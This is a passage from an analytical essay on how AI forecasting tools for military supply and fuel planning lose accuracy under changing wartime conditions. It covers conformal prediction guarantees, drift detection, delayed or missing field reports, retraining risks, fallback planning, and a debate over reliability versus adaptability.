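Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how sharply stock prices would move. In the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed percentage failed to cover the movements of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to their target. They also proved that the proportion of misses approaches the target rate, α, in the long run, whatever causes the data to change, even if an enemy chooses the changes.

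The guarantee takes effect too slowly to protect an army in the first weeks of a war. For a target α of 10%, the gap between the actual share of misses and the target is at most about (0.9 + γ) / (γ × number of forecasts), where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05, it takes 190 daily forecasts to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, it takes 1,810, or about five years. A larger step reacts faster but makes the ranges swing more. The guarantee also covers only how many misses there are, not when they happen, so they could all fall on the days of heaviest fighting.

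Later researchers have kept the basic rule and tried to make it adapt faster, as in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025). *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the original rule with systems that plan using a learned model of the world.

### How models age

Computer security offers measured evidence of how models age, because attackers keep changing their methods and defenders keep dated records. The main military study is now old. It was published in January 2024 in the RAND series that includes the back-test on A-10C parts. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues examined AI models that detect malware and network intrusions, and found that distribution shift affects standard datasets for both tasks and can significantly limit how well the models work.

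They recommend dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how fast old data lose their value, and then using that rate to estimate how long a model will last before it needs complete retraining. For example, if accuracy starts at 95%, falls by two points a month and must stay above 85%, the model has a shelf life of five months. They also suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares old and new values of one input:

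D = the largest gap between F_old(x) and F_new(x),

where F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If 10% of the days in the records were below freezing and 60% of recent days are, D is at least 0.5.

The study also found that recent data matter, but training only on recent data limits a model's accuracy because there is less to learn from. The problem persists in newer models. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android malware for studying change over time, reports that earlier work found large losses in detection as new kinds of malware appeared.

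How long a model will stay accurate is easiest to estimate when conditions change steadily. Malware may change gradually on average because it comes from many independent authors, whereas one army can introduce a new jammer along a whole front. A fuel or parts model could stay accurate for years in peacetime but be out of date in the second week of a war.

### What war does to the checks

Error and probability checks depend on reports from the field, which often arrive late in war. When Oda delayed outcomes by 1,000 cases in the simulations, the monitor took 1,000 cases longer to detect a shift in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, but no longer to detect a shift in the inputs themselves. If reports from the front take three weeks, the alarm that would have sounded after two and a half weeks sounds after five and a half.

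Missing reports can be worse than late ones because they can hide a forecast error. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that units with poor communications may not transmit their status accurately, while a single sensor elsewhere may flood the system with data. Suppose a model forecasts that ten battalions will need an average of four copies of a part each. Seven do need four, but the three under attack need 12 each, so the true average is 6.4. If jamming stops those three from reporting, the reported average is four, which matches the forecast and triggers no alarm. Staff should therefore also treat a drop in the number of reports as a warning.

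An alarm can also fail to sound because unmet demand never enters the records. If a depot receives only six of a part each week and records only what it hands out, an alarm set to sound above eight never will, even if units need 20. Recording unfilled requests would help only if crews still file them. A safer rule is to treat demand as at least six in any week that ends with an empty shelf.

An enemy can also plant false data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) ranks access to a system's training data, operational data, model or output among the most likely risks to military AI. An enemy who could alter fuel reports might keep them close to the forecast while a brigade ran out of fuel, or make good forecasts look wrong often enough that the staff abandoned the tool. Comparing two independent counts, such as reported fuel use and the number of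 tankers that came back empty, makes either deception harder.

### When retraining helps

An army should retrain a model only when a relationship shift is going to last and enough reliable outcomes have arrived. In Oda's simulations, retraining after relationship shifts raised accuracy from 60% to 86% in one setting and from 87% to 92% in another. After an input shift, retraining on 2,000 new outcomes raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because the old model was still right about most cases.

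A model retrained on incomplete records of demand will make inaccurate forecasts. Suppose true demand for a part has risen to an average of eight a week, but the depot has only six. It will issue about 5.6 a week on average. A model retrained on those figures will forecast less than the true need. If the planner then cuts the weekly stock to five, the average issued falls to 4.8. Each round of retraining makes the shortage worse, even as the forecasts match the records more closely.

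Retraining a model on a new threat can also make it worse at handling older ones. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added disguised malware to a detector's training data. The detector got better at recognising that kind of disguised malware but worse on a broad collection of other malware. A supply model retrained on three weeks of siege data might similarly forecast less accurately once the army starts moving again.

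Before replacing a model, staff can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and test both on older and recent cases. They should also keep the old version, in case the new data reflect only a short surge or are false.

### What to fall back on

The quickest fallback is another forecast that the staff already have. For weather, a physics-based model works well because it makes different mistakes from an AI model, which is also why weather services combine the two. For supply, the usual fallback is a planning table or a moving average. Either may fail for the same reason as the AI model, but staff can more easily see why and correct it by hand.

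Switching between two forecasts works only if the alarm that triggers the switch is reliable. In the example of the British "at least equivalent" rule, the fuel tool did better on familiar days and the planning table did better on unfamiliar ones. In a war where 60% of days are unfamiliar, the table alone fails on 11.8% of days. If staff use the tool but switch to the table when an alarm sounds, and the alarm catches 80% of unfamiliar days, the forecasts fail on 13.6% of days. Switching beats using the table alone only if the alarm catches more than 92% of unfamiliar days, and false alarms would raise that threshold. In such a war, it may be safer to start with the table and use the tool only where it has proved reliable.

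Spare stocks help even if nobody notices that the forecast has failed, because the parts are already there. But they cost money and take up transport, and they help only if the army has stocked the right item. Zhang and colleagues advise penalising low forecasts more heavily, which has the same effect as a larger stock.

Faster delivery shortens the period a planner has to forecast. Suppose average demand for a part is four a week and delivery takes eight weeks. The planner needs 44 in stock to keep the risk of running out at about 2%. If demand doubles, units need 64 on average over the eight weeks and run about 20 short. If delivery takes one week, a stock of eight keeps the risk about the same. Doubled demand then leaves units about one short in the first week, and the planner can order more. Improvised resupply made up for many poor forecasts in Desert Storm, but an army can't count on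 it against an enemy that can hit airfields and ports.

A commander can also choose a plan that stays acceptable under several forecasts. The table shows how many of the next ten days a brigade would have enough fuel under each of two made-up plans.

| Plan | Forecast is right | Main road closes | Fuel use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large depot on the main road | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Two smaller depots on different roads | 8 | 7 | 7 |

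If the brigade needs fuel for at least six days, only the second plan is acceptable in all three cases. If the two bad cases are equally likely, the first plan gives more days on average only when the chance that the forecast is right exceeds about 64%. To choose, the commander only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, not estimate it exactly. This approach is limited because it covers only the cases that somebody thought to list.

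Human judgement can draw on facts missing from the data, such as a captured order or a rumour that the enemy has new drones. Probasco and colleagues argue that ordinary intelligence analysis is more valuable than AI when observations are scarce. But human judgement is slow, and people used to a tool tend to defer to it. A staff that has relied on the software for a year may also have lost the skill of planning without it, so it needs to practise doing so regularly.

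Someone must also have the authority to switch to the fallback. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set criteria for using a tool, keep its deployment reversible and end that deployment when conditions change. They also want units to log the tool's performance, renew their certification often and appoint an AI safety officer.

Those 2024 recommendations don't show what units do. The Pentagon's test manual, the Defense Logistics Agency's plans for Bradley parts and the Government Accountability Office's survey of AI projects all cover monitoring. But none gives alarm limits, detection times or the number of times a unit returned to its old method, so they aren't evidence that monitoring works in practice.

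### Whether adapting matters more than reliability

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that armies pay too much attention to whether a model is reliable. Reliability is a good standard for software that identifies vehicles, because someone can check the answer and retrain the model, but a poor one for plans and predictions of what an enemy intends. A failed plan may still have been the best available, and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern in the data.

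Pfaff would judge the whole team of people and machines by how well it fits its surroundings. The team should notice what matters, find plausible explanations and revise them when events prove them wrong. Staff would assess this in every decision cycle and look for signs that their understanding was drifting from conditions on the ground. In this view, the side that adapts faster would have the advantage in war.

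Suppose team A's tool gives bad forecasts on 5% of days while it is up to date, and the team takes 30 days to adapt after the enemy changes tactics. Team B's tool gives bad forecasts on 10% of days while it is up to date, but the team adapts in 10 days. After a change in tactics, half of each team's forecasts are bad until the team adapts.

| Time between enemy changes | Bad forecasts, team A | Bad forecasts, team B |
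|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 37% | 20% |
| 190 days | 12% | 12% |
| 2 years | 7% | 11% |

Team B does better if the enemy changes its tactics more often than about every six months. Pfaff's argument is therefore convincing for jamming in Ukraine, but the more reliable model is more useful for routine maintenance at home, where conditions change slowly.

Pfaff also cites the philosopher John Zerilli and others, who argue that an AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Whether this is true depends on how much more closely people watch a less reliable tool. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and officers catch a fifth of its errors, they miss errors in 0.8% of its output. If another tool is wrong 10% of the time and they catch nine-tenths of its errors, they miss errors in 1% of its output, so the less reliable tool does slightly more harm. Officers would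 have to catch more than 92% of its errors for it to be safer.

The commentary contains no test data and no way to measure fit. An exercise could supply some data. The opposing force would change its tactics halfway through without warning, and observers would record how long each staff took to notice, how long it took to correct its plans and how much it lost in the meantime. Some staffs would use a more accurate tool and others one that is easier to correct. A team that adapts quickly would still need accurate reports of outcomes to know when to change its mind, and those same reports are needed to keep a model reliable.
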